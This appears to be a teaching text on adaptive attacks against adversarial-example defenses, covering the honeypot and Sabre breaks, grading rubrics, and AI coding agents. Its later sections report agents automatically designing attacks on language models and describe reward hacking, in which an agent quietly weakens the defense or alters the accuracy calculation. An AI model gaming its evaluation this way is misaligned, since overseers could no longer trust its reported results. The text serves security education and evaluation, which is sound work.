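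### Second case: the honeypot defense

In security, a honeypot is a fake target that lures attackers into revealing themselves. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, apply this idea to image classifiers. They add a faint pattern of small squares, called a trapdoor, to some training images and teach the network to give those images a particular label. Each label can have its own trapdoor. An attacker following the gradient should find this easy shortcut before any natural weakness.

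The detector knows what the shortcut looks like from the inside. For each trapdoor, the designers average the network's internal signals over many images that contain the pattern. This average, φ, is the trapdoor's signature. For a new image with internal signals h(x), the detector computes the cosine similarity

s(x) = h(x)·φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖)

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of natural images, Shan and colleagues caught at least 94% of the images from six standard attacks.

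Carlini measured progress with the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen natural one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rates adversarial images as less suspicious than natural ones.

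The timestamps of Carlini's recording show how the break developed.

| Minute | What happened | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the code and set up tools for testing attacks | |
| 26 | Began an ordinary PGD attack | |
| 44 | Matched the result in the defense paper | |
| 59 | Began a stronger attack with a new loss | |
| 72 | Confirmed the first break | 0.40 |
| 74 | Began splitting the loss into two modes | |
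| 116 | Confirmed a much stronger break | 0.25 |
| 125 | Adjusted settings and tried further ideas | |
| 142 | Finished after running the attack for longer | 0.017 |

The baseline attack raised only the cross-entropy loss, so nothing stopped it from walking into the trapdoor. The first change added a penalty for looking like the signature. As Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, explains, the new goal was to maximize

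cross-entropy loss − λ × s(x).

Carlini found λ by trial and error. A value of 5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked. The attack's AUC is 0.46 in the written account and 0.40 in the recording, both below chance.

The second change removed λ. At each step, the attack checks whether the classifier already gives the wrong label. If so, the attack lowers s(x) instead of using its budget to raise the cross-entropy loss further. If not, it raises the loss.

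However, the two goals often pull in opposite directions, so one step can undo the last. The written account describes a third change, which removes from the classifier's gradient the part that would affect the detector. Let a be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and b the gradient of s(x). The attack moves along

a − ((a·b) / (b·b)) × b.

For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0), then a·b = 6 and b·b = 4, so the result is (3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). A small step in this direction still raises the cross-entropy loss but leaves s(x) unchanged. Carlini's printed formula divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths instead of by b·b. Here it gives (1.8, 4), and a step in that direction still makes the image more suspicious, so a student shouldn't use the formula without normalizing the gradients first. Taking the sign of the result, as ordinary PGD does, can cause the same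 problem.

With the final attack, a detector set to reject 10% of natural images caught no adversarial ones. Shan and colleagues had assumed that attackers couldn't see the detector, but keeping the signature secret didn't help. The defense works only if ordinary attacks produce images that resemble the signature, so an attacker can make many such images, average their internal signals, and use the result as an estimate of φ.

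Shan and colleagues added Carlini's attacks to their paper and acknowledged that the attacks broke the basic defense. They also tested a version that compares only a random selection of internal signals. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 90% to 40% when the defense used 5% of the signals. Carlini left open whether the revised defense works.

Bryniarski and colleagues answered it in 2021 by attacking a CIFAR-10 version with random selection. They aimed each image at a randomly chosen wrong label, with a budget of 0.01 and a detector that rejected 5% of natural images. Alternating between the two goals succeeded 99.8% of the time, and removing the conflicting part of the gradient raised this to 100%. The defense paper had reported a 2% success rate. With a stricter detector that rejected half of all natural images, removing the conflicting part raised success from 50.5% to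 93%. The same approach broke three other published detectors.

### How mechanical is breaking a defense?

After the recording, Carlini wrote that breaking defenses is "often a purely mechanical process without much deep thought required". Earlier that year, in their study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all of them and that every adaptive attack needs careful tuning.

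The two views are compatible if "mechanical" refers to the tools. The attacks on the thirteen defenses used known methods, and the honeypot break was gradient descent with a better loss. Carlini is partly complaining about the defenses, because a break this simple shows that one idea failed but doesn't reveal much about adversarial examples in general.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) showed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that much of the work is routine. Their program tried removing a defense's layers or replacing the layers' gradients, then searched combinations of known attacks, losses and settings. It found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses. They left inventing new attack methods to human experts.

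Choosing among the tools is harder to turn into a routine. The most common theme in the 2020 study, attacking the whole defense, applied to only seven of the thirteen defenses. A student who always used BPDA and EOT would have missed the badly designed loss in the defense with one detector per class. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

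The honeypot defense provides the best evidence that building an adaptive attack is not purely mechanical. Its designers had already tried an attack with the same weighted loss as Carlini's first successful one, but theirs failed. Carlini could not explain the difference, which may have come from a setting or a bug that neither side noticed.

Carlini's experience also makes the task look easier in the recording than it is. He had used the weighted loss in 2017 to break other detectors, so he knew what to try after reproducing the baseline. A beginner would have to find that idea, work out that λ was the problem when it failed, and decide whether an AUC of 0.46 was a success or a bug. Carlini calls two and a half hours typical, but that is for people who have broken many defenses, so we can't tell from the recording how long a student would need.

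Even experts can't build an adaptive attack simply by following a procedure. Tramèr and colleagues found the simplest attack on the generative classifier only after building a more complicated one.

Writing and testing the attack is mostly routine for a student, but working out why the defense resists the standard attack is not. An assignment that identifies the obstacle and specifies "BPDA on the filter" leaves only the routine part. Instructors who want students to learn to diagnose a defense should give them its code and claimed accuracy and let them find the obstacle themselves.

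## Checking and grading the result

After a successful attack, a student has a set of altered images and an accuracy figure. The student wrote or edited the code that produced the figure, so a grader shouldn't have to trust it. The saved images are better evidence if the student also hands in the originals, the true labels and the exact version of the defense.

### Checking a claimed break

While making the images, the student may change a copy of the defense in any way that helps. The final classification has to come from an unmodified copy, because otherwise the result would describe a different model. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, did this with Sabre, the defense with the impossible MNIST figures. Sabre's third release rounded values inside its filter to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and left about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.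 Carlini disabled the rounding while making the images and restored it for the final test, where accuracy was 0%.

A grader can check a submission in this order:

1. Download a fresh copy of the defense's code and weights, in the version the student recorded, and apply only the repairs listed in the student's log.
2. Classify the unaltered images and compare the accuracy with the paper's. In Sabre's fourth release, the MNIST model's clean accuracy was only 10%, so no attack on it could have shown anything.
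3. Compare each altered image with its own original. Every value has to be a valid pixel value and within the budget.
4. Confirm that the distance measure, the budget and the attacker's knowledge match the defense's threat model.
5. Classify the altered images, repeatedly if the defense is randomized.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) combines the third and fifth checks by counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassifies the altered image and the change is within the budget. An image that exceeds the budget counts as a failed attack and stays in the total. If 600 of 1,000 altered images fool the model but 100 of those 600 exceed the budget, robust accuracy is 50%. Ignoring the budget would give 40%, and dropping the 100 images from the total would give 44%.

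The budget is easiest to check when images are saved as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, rounding to whole numbers can't push a change past the limit, but it can make a barely successful attack fail, so the student should measure accuracy on the saved images. Some papers state the budget as 0.031, slightly less than 8/255 (about 0.0314). A change of 8 pixel levels then exceeds the limit, so the student should save decimal values instead.

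The grader shouldn't object to an attack for taking thousands of steps. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting the attacker's computing power is not meaningful, since a defense doesn't become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Repeating the test for a randomized defense

A randomized defense sometimes misclassifies an image by chance. The generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked did so even with unaltered digits. At an error rate of 5%, a student who submitted one unaltered digit 20 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one error. To avoid counting such errors as successful attacks, the student should choose one altered version of each image and then classify it with new random draws.

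Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if the model misclassifies the image ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning had 0% accuracy in their ordinary test at a budget of 0.031, and its accuracy stayed below 10% under the stricter rule. The rule is harsh on attacks because an image that fools the model 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Students should report both the average accuracy over ten runs and the accuracy under the stricter rule.

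### Scoring each image by its worst result

Students usually end up with several attacks that work on different images. Suppose a student runs two attacks on the same ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly at first.

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 50% |
| B | 4–8 | 50% |
| Whichever works on each image | 1–8 | 20% |

The correct accuracy is 20%, because a white-box attacker can try both attacks on a private copy of the model and keep whichever image works. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The student should take the minimum of c over all the attacks for each image, then average over the images. Averaging first and then picking the best attack gives 50%.

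In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring per image, although they note that the best single attack often gives a similar score. Per-image scoring also avoids inconclusive comparisons in which one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

Images that the model gets wrong before any attack count as wrong here too. Some papers leave them out, and the 32.8% reported for random resizing and padding, for example, covered only images the model had originally classified correctly. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right before an attack and still gets 450 of those right under attack, its accuracy under attack is 45% on all the images but 50% on those it first got right. A student who compares figures with different denominators could mistake that difference for a drop in accuracy.

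### How precise the figure is

For a result p on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 47% on 1,000 images, this is about 3 percentage points.

The formula fails on very small samples. In the five-image exercise on k-winners-take-all, one image out of five survived the final attack. The formula gives 20% plus or minus 35 points, which includes negative accuracies. An exact binomial calculation gives an interval from about 0.5% to 72%. When no images survive, the upper end of the exact interval is 52% for five images and about 0.4% for 1,000.

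Using the same images for both attacks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a student reproduces the 50% accuracy of adversarially trained ME-Net and then lowers it to 32%, with 1,000 images in each test. The margin of error on the 18-point drop is about 4.2 points if the tests use different images, but about 2.4 points if they use the same images and the student scores each image by the worse of its two results. The instructor should fix the list of images in advance so that nobody can choose a favorable sample afterward.

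These margins account only for chance in which images were sampled, not for weakness in the attack, so a measured robust accuracy of 47% with a margin of 3 points is compatible with a true robust accuracy of zero.

### What a failed attack shows

A valid break refutes the claim it targeted, because anyone can check the altered images. A failed attack shows only that one implementation of one attack failed with the settings used.

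An attack's results can depend heavily on its implementation. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came, across a range of budgets, to the lowest accuracy any of the attacks achieved. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version of APGD (the self-adjusting form of PGD) scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored 26%. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A student's attack may therefore fail because the library implements it poorly, even if the defense can be broken.

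A failed attack is still useful evidence if it was likely to succeed against a weak defense. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80% chance that a defense is weak, based on the record of broken defenses. If the attack would break 60% of weak defenses, its failure lowers that chance only to about 62%. If it would break 95% of them, its failure lowers the chance to about 17%. Nobody knows these success rates exactly, but the example shows why a student with a failed attack should work to show that the attack was strong.

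The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues is one way to check an attack. They used it on a detector that had a claimed robust accuracy of 99% and that nobody had independently re-evaluated. The passing score was 0.95. The original evaluation's attack, which ignored the detector, scored 0.26 when the detector accepted the planted examples and 0.63 when it rejected them. A new attack that copied the internal signals of ordinary images scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

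Students also have to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues had to decide this for the defense that has one detector per class, after their attacks left 11% accuracy on one version and 37% on the other. They thought much lower accuracy was unlikely, partly because both the defense and their attacks were simple, with few places for an error to go unnoticed. The detectors also produced recognizable pictures when an attack could change an image without limit, as other robust models do. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. A student who stops before accuracy reaches zero should give similar reasons.

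### Kinds of break

A full break removes all the robustness that the defense was supposed to add, even if accuracy stays above zero. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but almost all of that came from the underlying network. A partial break leaves accuracy well below the claimed level but above that of the undefended network. "Partial break" can also mean that an attack broke only one version of a defense. Carlini called the honeypot attack a partial break because it defeated the basic version and did not test the amended one.

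It is harder to tell whether the code or the idea is at fault. Sabre had different errors in successive releases:

- In the first, the evaluation replaced the gradient of a filter that was already differentiable with a much poorer approximation. Removing the replacement and running more steps brought accuracy to 0%.
- In the second, a new rounding function had a gradient that pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. After Carlini corrected for this, the attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST digits, which the defense had reduced to pure black and white. In an earlier study, attacks had succeeded on only 13% of digits with that reduction alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to be making things worse.
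- In the fourth, which dropped the rounding, the supplied PGD attack raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

From the first release alone, a student could have concluded that the evaluation was wrong and the released model was not robust, but not that filters of this kind can't work. The later failures, including the comparison with plain rounding, are stronger evidence against the design.

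Faulty code can also make a defense weaker than the idea behind it. The detector that counts attack steps used its own version of PGD, which didn't take the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, and they leave testing this as an exercise.

Defense-GAN was more robust in practice than in theory. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the defense's generator can produce. A perfect search for the closest generated image would leave those examples unchanged, so in principle the defense has 0% accuracy. The actual search is imperfect and alters them, so the practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

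A student can separate the two kinds of fault by correcting the error, confirming that clean accuracy hasn't changed, and attacking again. The table gives the strongest conclusion each result supports.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The paper reports an impossible figure | The evaluation contains a mistake, and the true robust accuracy is unknown |
| The attack breaks the released model | The claim is false for that model, budget and version of the code |
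| The attack also works after the student fixes the error | The design probably doesn't work as described |
| Accuracy falls only to that of the undefended network | The added component gives no measurable protection |
| The attack fails | This attack failed, and the tests of its strength suggest how much that means |

Even after breaking all thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that the techniques behind them had no merit.

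### A rubric

The rubric below has 100 marks, of which only 10 depend on how far accuracy falls. The last two columns show the marks for two imaginary students who attack the same defense, which has a claimed accuracy of 60% and an accuracy of 4% under the best known attack.

| Component | Marks | What earns full marks | Careful failure | Lucky success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced baseline | 15 | Clean accuracy and the paper's own attack both match, or the student explains the difference | 14 | 6 |
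| Written hypothesis | 15 | A dated prediction, made before the attack, of what stops the standard attacks and what would get past it | 13 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | 25 | Experiments that could have proved the hypothesis wrong, including the ones that led nowhere | 20 | 4 |
| Verification | 20 | Saved images that pass every check, per-image scoring and a margin of error | 17 | 15 |
| Conclusion | 15 | A claim no stronger than the evidence | 14 | 5 |
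| Strength of the attack | 10 | Accuracy as low as the best known figure | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 | 43 |

The first student reproduces the 60% accuracy, predicts that randomness is spoiling the gradient, and confirms that the attack works better with the randomness fixed. Averaging gradients lowers the full defense's accuracy only to 55%. The attack scores 0.7 on the planted-example test, and the student concludes that the attack is too weak to show whether the defense works. The second student runs every attack in a library with its default settings until one lowers accuracy to 4%. The saved images are valid, but the student can't explain why that attack worked and concludes that "input filters are useless".

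Diagnosis carries the most marks because it is the least routine part of the work. The hypothesis needs a date because a student who already knows what worked can easily invent a tidy line of reasoning. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by describing their steps in the order they took them. The instructor can collect the hypothesis a week before the rest of the assignment.

For the last component, the instructor can base marks on the share of the known gap that the student closes. The first student closed 5 of the 56 points between 60% and 4%, or about 9%, which earns one mark. If nobody has broken the defense, the undefended network's accuracy can replace the best known figure. Images that fail the checks earn no marks for this component, however low the reported accuracy.

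### Grading by attack success alone

The alternative is to grade only the accuracy that remains after the attack. Carlini and colleagues score AI agents this way in *AutoAdvExBench*. Each agent submits 1,000 altered images within a fixed budget and may use any method to make them. If a single pass mark is needed, *AutoAdvExBench* counts a defense as broken when its robust accuracy is below half its clean accuracy.

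If the grade depends only on how well the attack works, a computer can assign it in minutes, every student faces the same standard, and a polished report can't hide a weak attack. This also matches the security question, which is whether an attacker can break the system, even by luck. With the rubric, two graders may disagree about a diagnosis, and grading a class of 30 takes ten hours at 20 minutes per report.

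A student's result depends heavily on the target, which may be a defense that falls to a one-line change or one that kept 37% accuracy against experts. The half-accuracy rule can also mislead. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, only 0.4 points above the halfway mark. On a sample of 1,000 images, chance alone could make this model, the best-tested defense in the field, count as broken. Mixup inference illustrates the opposite problem, in which a defense loses its entire claimed gain but stays above half its clean accuracy.

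Grading only on whether the attack succeeds is reasonable for a competition in which everyone attacks the same models. In an assignment meant to teach evaluation, it gives students no credit for finding out why an attack failed and tempts them to copy a published one. Splitting the marks evenly between accuracy and a report, as National Taiwan University did in 2024, falls between grading a competition and grading to teach evaluation. An instructor who gives everyone the same defense could move 10 or 15 marks from diagnosis to attack strength without making grades depend mainly on luck.

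### Letting the authors check it

If the break is new, the student should let the defense's authors check it before making it public. They know their code best and may spot a wrong setting or outdated weights in minutes. They can also clarify what they meant to claim. For example, Athalye and colleagues broke a defense that rebuilds an image from patches of other images, and its developers pointed out that it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it does this. The student should include a response like this in the report, even though it doesn't invalidate a white-box break.

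Tramèr and colleagues contacted thirteen teams before publishing, following the computer security custom of responsible disclosure, which is to tell the affected people first and the public after a reasonable time. Twelve teams confirmed the new results, and one didn't answer the first message. Tramèr and colleagues didn't believe any deployed system relied on these defenses, so the main benefit of contacting the teams was a check on their own work.

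The message can be short. The student should give the version of the code, the claimed and measured accuracy, and a link to the images, and ask whether they ran the defense as intended. The student should also name a date, perhaps a month away, after which they plan to publish. The instructor should read the message before it is sent.

The exchange doesn't always go smoothly. By Carlini's account, Sabre's authors responded to the second break by saying the defense needed another adjustment, but didn't supply it. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks, asked the conference's program chairs for help, and then published, promising to update the analysis if new code appeared. The code arrived about three weeks later, and Carlini broke it the same day. Sabre's authors hadn't yet released a trained CIFAR-10 model when Carlini wrote the first version of the paper, so Carlini trained one with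 their code, attacked that, and said so in the paper.

A student should name the exact version tested and keep the result separate from anything released later. If the authors don't reply, the student can't count that as confirmation of the break, but doesn't have to wait indefinitely for an answer. The grade shouldn't depend on a reply, which may come after the semester ends.

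## AI coding agents and the assignment

A grader can use saved images to check an attack without trusting the student's code, but the images don't show who wrote that code. The student may have left most of the work to an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and respond to the results. Whether this undermines the assignment depends on how well agents break defenses and on what the instructor grades.

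### What agents could do in 2025

The best measurements come from the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark, which Carlini and colleagues described in a March 2025 preprint. For each of the 24 simplified defenses and 51 real implementations, the agent must return 1,000 images, each altered by no more than the customary amount. Computing time and failed attempts are unlimited. The defenses average 85.8% accuracy on the unaltered images, and an attack succeeds if it cuts a defense's accuracy to less than half its original value.

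In July 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a later version with newer models at the machine learning conference ICML. The single agents in the table all use Claude models from the AI company Anthropic.

| Version | Agent | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Preprint, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
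| ICML, July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML, July 2025 | Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate. One table in the preprint shows six successes out of 51, or 12%, while a caption gives nine, or 17%. The adversarially trained networks in the real set also lower the scores. The best attack on TRADES, one of these networks, reduced its accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%. This attack counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule, although much of the remaining accuracy may be real robustness.

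The real set also includes defenses that an instructor might assign. Four of the six agents in the preprint broke the original code for k-winners-take-all, and the strongest attack reduced the defense's accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

### Where the agents got stuck

Carlini and colleagues helped these agents a lot by splitting the work into the four stages from forward pass to PGD and supplying tools to check each one. When they gave the models only the paper and the code and asked for an attack, no attack worked, even after eight tries. Letting the models see the error messages and revise their code up to 30 times produced at most three successes per model.

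The stage counts for the real defenses show where the agents failed. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable forward pass | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM attack | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD attack | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the preprint's best agent on real code, failed on 40 of the 51 defenses. Half of those failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. Many defenses alter images with ordinary Python code, which is hard to rewrite as the array operations that a gradient attack needs. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of the library, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in it.

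The other 20 failures had more to do with adversarial examples. Nine defenses had a working forward pass but no gradient, usually because of a component with no obvious smooth substitute. In another nine cases, the agent computed a gradient that pointed in a useless direction. In the last two, the agent failed at the PGD stage because it never found the right fix for masked gradients.

The simplified exercises remove most of the trouble with code, so the gap between the two sets of defenses should shrink as agents get better at handling messy repositories. Agents have improved quickly at this since 2025.

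### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of their targets. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but it doesn't rule out a program that picks a different strategy for each defense.

Yao and colleagues built such a program a year later. It first chooses which of the network's layers to remove or give a substitute gradient, then tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images. It drops the weakest three quarters, tests the rest on twice as many images, and repeats this until one is left. It then runs the search again on the images where that attack failed to fool the network, and adds the new attack to the first.

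AutoAttack left one defense with a detector at 77.64% robust accuracy. The defense's designers had reduced its robust accuracy to 31.6% by combining an adaptive attack with black-box attacks. The program reduced it to 26.87% with a sequence of eight attacks, although its building blocks didn't include a central part of the designers' attack.

People still had to choose the search's building blocks and limits, which could matter a great deal. When the program had only a few seconds per image for each attack, an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all kept 63.56% accuracy at 4/255. With 30 seconds, its accuracy fell to 17.70%, and the search took about 26 hours. A user who accepted the first result would have overestimated the defense, just as an evaluator who runs too few PGD steps does.

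Language models then began writing the attack code. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) broke a defense published at a leading security conference by having GPT-4 write all the attack code from his instructions. GPT-4 succeeded even when the instructions were ambiguous, and it sometimes wrote the code faster than Carlini could have. The attack showed that the defense was no more robust than an undefended network. But the work still relied on Carlini's expertise to notice the warning signs in the original evaluation and decide what to try.

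By 2026, agents could also design the attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published attacks on language models, the results of those attacks, and a program that tested new ones using a fixed amount of computation. The agents repeatedly proposed an attack algorithm, tested it and revised it. They developed the best new algorithm on other models, but it still succeeded every time against a language model trained to resist attacks, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

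Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. Agents that started with only one published attack did much worse. The image defenses have likewise mostly fallen to known techniques applied carefully. *Claudini* argues that an automated search of this kind should now be the minimum test for any new defense.

The 2020 claim therefore still holds for fixed procedures, but machines can now do much of the tuning that was thought to require people. How much of it they can do for image classifiers in late 2026 is uncertain. *Claudini* still quotes the preprint's figures of 21% and 75% for *AutoAdvExBench*, so newer scores, if they exist, aren't widely known. Those figures describe models more than a year and a half old. It is safest for an instructor to assume that a current agent can solve almost any simplified exercise and can break many of the real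 defenses with published breaks.

### What a working attack says about the student

Suppose half the students in a class understand why a defense fails. Without agents, 80% of those students produce a working attack, and so do 20% of the others, through luck or copying. A student with a working attack then has an 80% chance of understanding the defense. If agents raise the two rates to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for the class as a whole. The numbers are invented, but a working attack is weak evidence of understanding whenever a tool helps both groups succeed almost equally often.

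Simplified exercises are the easiest for coding agents to solve, and an ensemble of agents had already broken 87% of them by mid-2025. They are still good practice for a student who wants to learn, just as arithmetic exercises are despite calculators, but they shouldn't carry many marks as unsupervised homework.

Assigning harder software isn't a good answer. An instructor could choose a TensorFlow 1 repository because agents failed on all of them in early 2025, but students would lose days to the same outdated library. The protection would also disappear once agents could handle the library, which may have already happened.

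### Disclosure rules

Swarthmore College allows AI assistants as a study aid in its fall 2026 seminar, for explanation, understanding and checking grammar. Students must include a note at the top of each submission saying which tools they used and how, and they must still be able to explain every line of code. They may not paste a model's output as their own writing, or use AI to generate text for presentations or final reports. Breaking these rules counts as academic dishonesty.

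A disclosure note helps the grader interpret the rest of the work. If a student writes that an agent suggested averaging the gradients, the grader can ask why that helped. But the note depends on the student's honesty, and even a truthful note doesn't show how well the student understands the work.

The policy is also somewhat unclear about AI-written code. The requirement to explain every line would make sense as a condition for using such code, but the permitted uses don't include writing code, and a separate rule requires submitted code to be the student's own. An instructor who borrows the policy should state whether an agent may write the attack.

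The seminar relies on disclosure, but also on in-lab quizzes and paper presentations, which each count for 20% of the grade. Ten minutes of questions follow each 15-minute presentation.

### Oral defense

A rule that students must be able to explain their code has little effect unless someone asks them to explain it. The most useful questions are about changes to the code, because a student can memorize an explanation of the code as it stands. For example, a student who used BPDA may have written `x + (g(x) - x).detach()` to get past a filter that rounds pixel values. The instructor can ask what would happen without `.detach()`. The two copies of x would then cancel, leaving the gradient of the rounding, which is zero almost everywhere, so the attack would stop changing the image. The student's answer can be checked in a minute by running the changed code.

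Oral exams of 15 minutes per student take seven and a half hours for a class of 30. That is manageable for most seminars but not for a course with 300 students, where an instructor might interview a random sample. Oral exams also favor confident speakers, and two examiners may judge the same answer differently. Asking everyone the same kinds of questions and letting students point at the code or sketch an answer reduce both problems.

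It isn't much of a problem if a student uses an agent to prepare for the interview, because a student who can correctly predict the effect of an unfamiliar change has learned what the assignment was meant to teach.

### Predictions written before running

The grading rubric already includes marks for a dated hypothesis, but coding agents make the date weaker evidence that the student wrote the hypothesis before the defense was broken. A student can have an agent break the defense first and then submit the result as a prediction.

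A supervised session solves this problem. Students could get the code for ME-Net and predict, without a computer, the effect of two changes that Tramèr and colleagues made to the attack: averaging gradients at each step, which helped, and using a more exact gradient for the deleted pixels, which didn't. Few students will get the second answer right, so most of the marks should go to the reasons they give. A whole class can do this at once, so it takes much less staff time than interviews.

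A short written test covers only a few decisions, so it can't show whether a student would keep a long investigation organized or notice an unexpected result.

### Auditing an agent's attack

Instructors could also give students an attack written by an agent and ask whether its result is valid, which tests evaluation directly. They could take examples from the website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which has logs of the preprint's agents, sorted by model and defense, with the accuracy before and after each attack.

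Some of the results that Carlini and colleagues list would make good exercises:

- Two agents attacked the honeypot defense and left its accuracy at exactly 37.7%, the same as without an attack. Did they return the original images?
- Two agents attacked the third release of Sabre, and its accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.2% and 88.3%. Did their attacks move in the wrong direction? Another agent reduced accuracy to 18.6%.
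- The DISCO defense had a clean accuracy of only 8.9%. Did the model load correctly?

Students can't answer any of these questions from the figures alone, so they have to find the cause in the code or the log. The instructor should also include successful attacks. Some should be sound, so that students can't do well by rejecting everything, and others should have planted faults, such as images that exceed the budget or a final test on a modified copy of the defense.

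Coding agents make checking results a practical skill as well as a test. *Claudini* let people step in if an agent began reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the intended task. An agent attacking an image defense could do this by quietly weakening the defense or changing the accuracy calculation. Whoever reports the result has to be able to catch such changes.

A student can have a second agent audit the log, so part of the audit should take place in class or be followed by an oral question. Students who only check finished attacks also don't practice building them, so the audit works better as an addition to the main project than as a replacement.

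### Newly modified defenses

An instructor can also change a published defense so that the known attack no longer applies directly. This stops students from copying an answer, but it probably does little against agents, which can read the modified code. Carlini and colleagues ran a related test in 2025. They worried that models might have seen published attacks on some defenses during training, so they gave the agents the attack papers. Success rates didn't rise significantly, so the agents probably weren't relying on memory of the published attacks and would probably have done about as well without it.

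Modifying a defense also makes work for the instructor, who has to retrain it, break it and record the remaining accuracy. A small change can accidentally make the defense much easier or harder to break. Giving every student a different version would multiply the instructor's work and make grades harder to compare. One modified defense per year for the whole class is enough to prevent copying from earlier classes.

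### A workable combination

A ban on agents is hard to enforce outside the classroom, and it would keep students from learning to use tools they will have at work. For the main project, an instructor could allow agents, require students to disclose their use, and grade hypothesis and diagnosis through supervised work. A prediction test early in the semester would show who needs help. An audit in the middle would prepare students to check their own results, and a short interview at the end would cover the attack each student submitted. The simplified exercises could be ungraded practice for the prediction test, so a student who had an agent solve them would gain nothing.

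If agents are allowed, all students should have the same one. In the March 2025 results, changing the model raised the number of real defenses an agent broke from three to eleven, so students' grades could depend heavily on which model they used.
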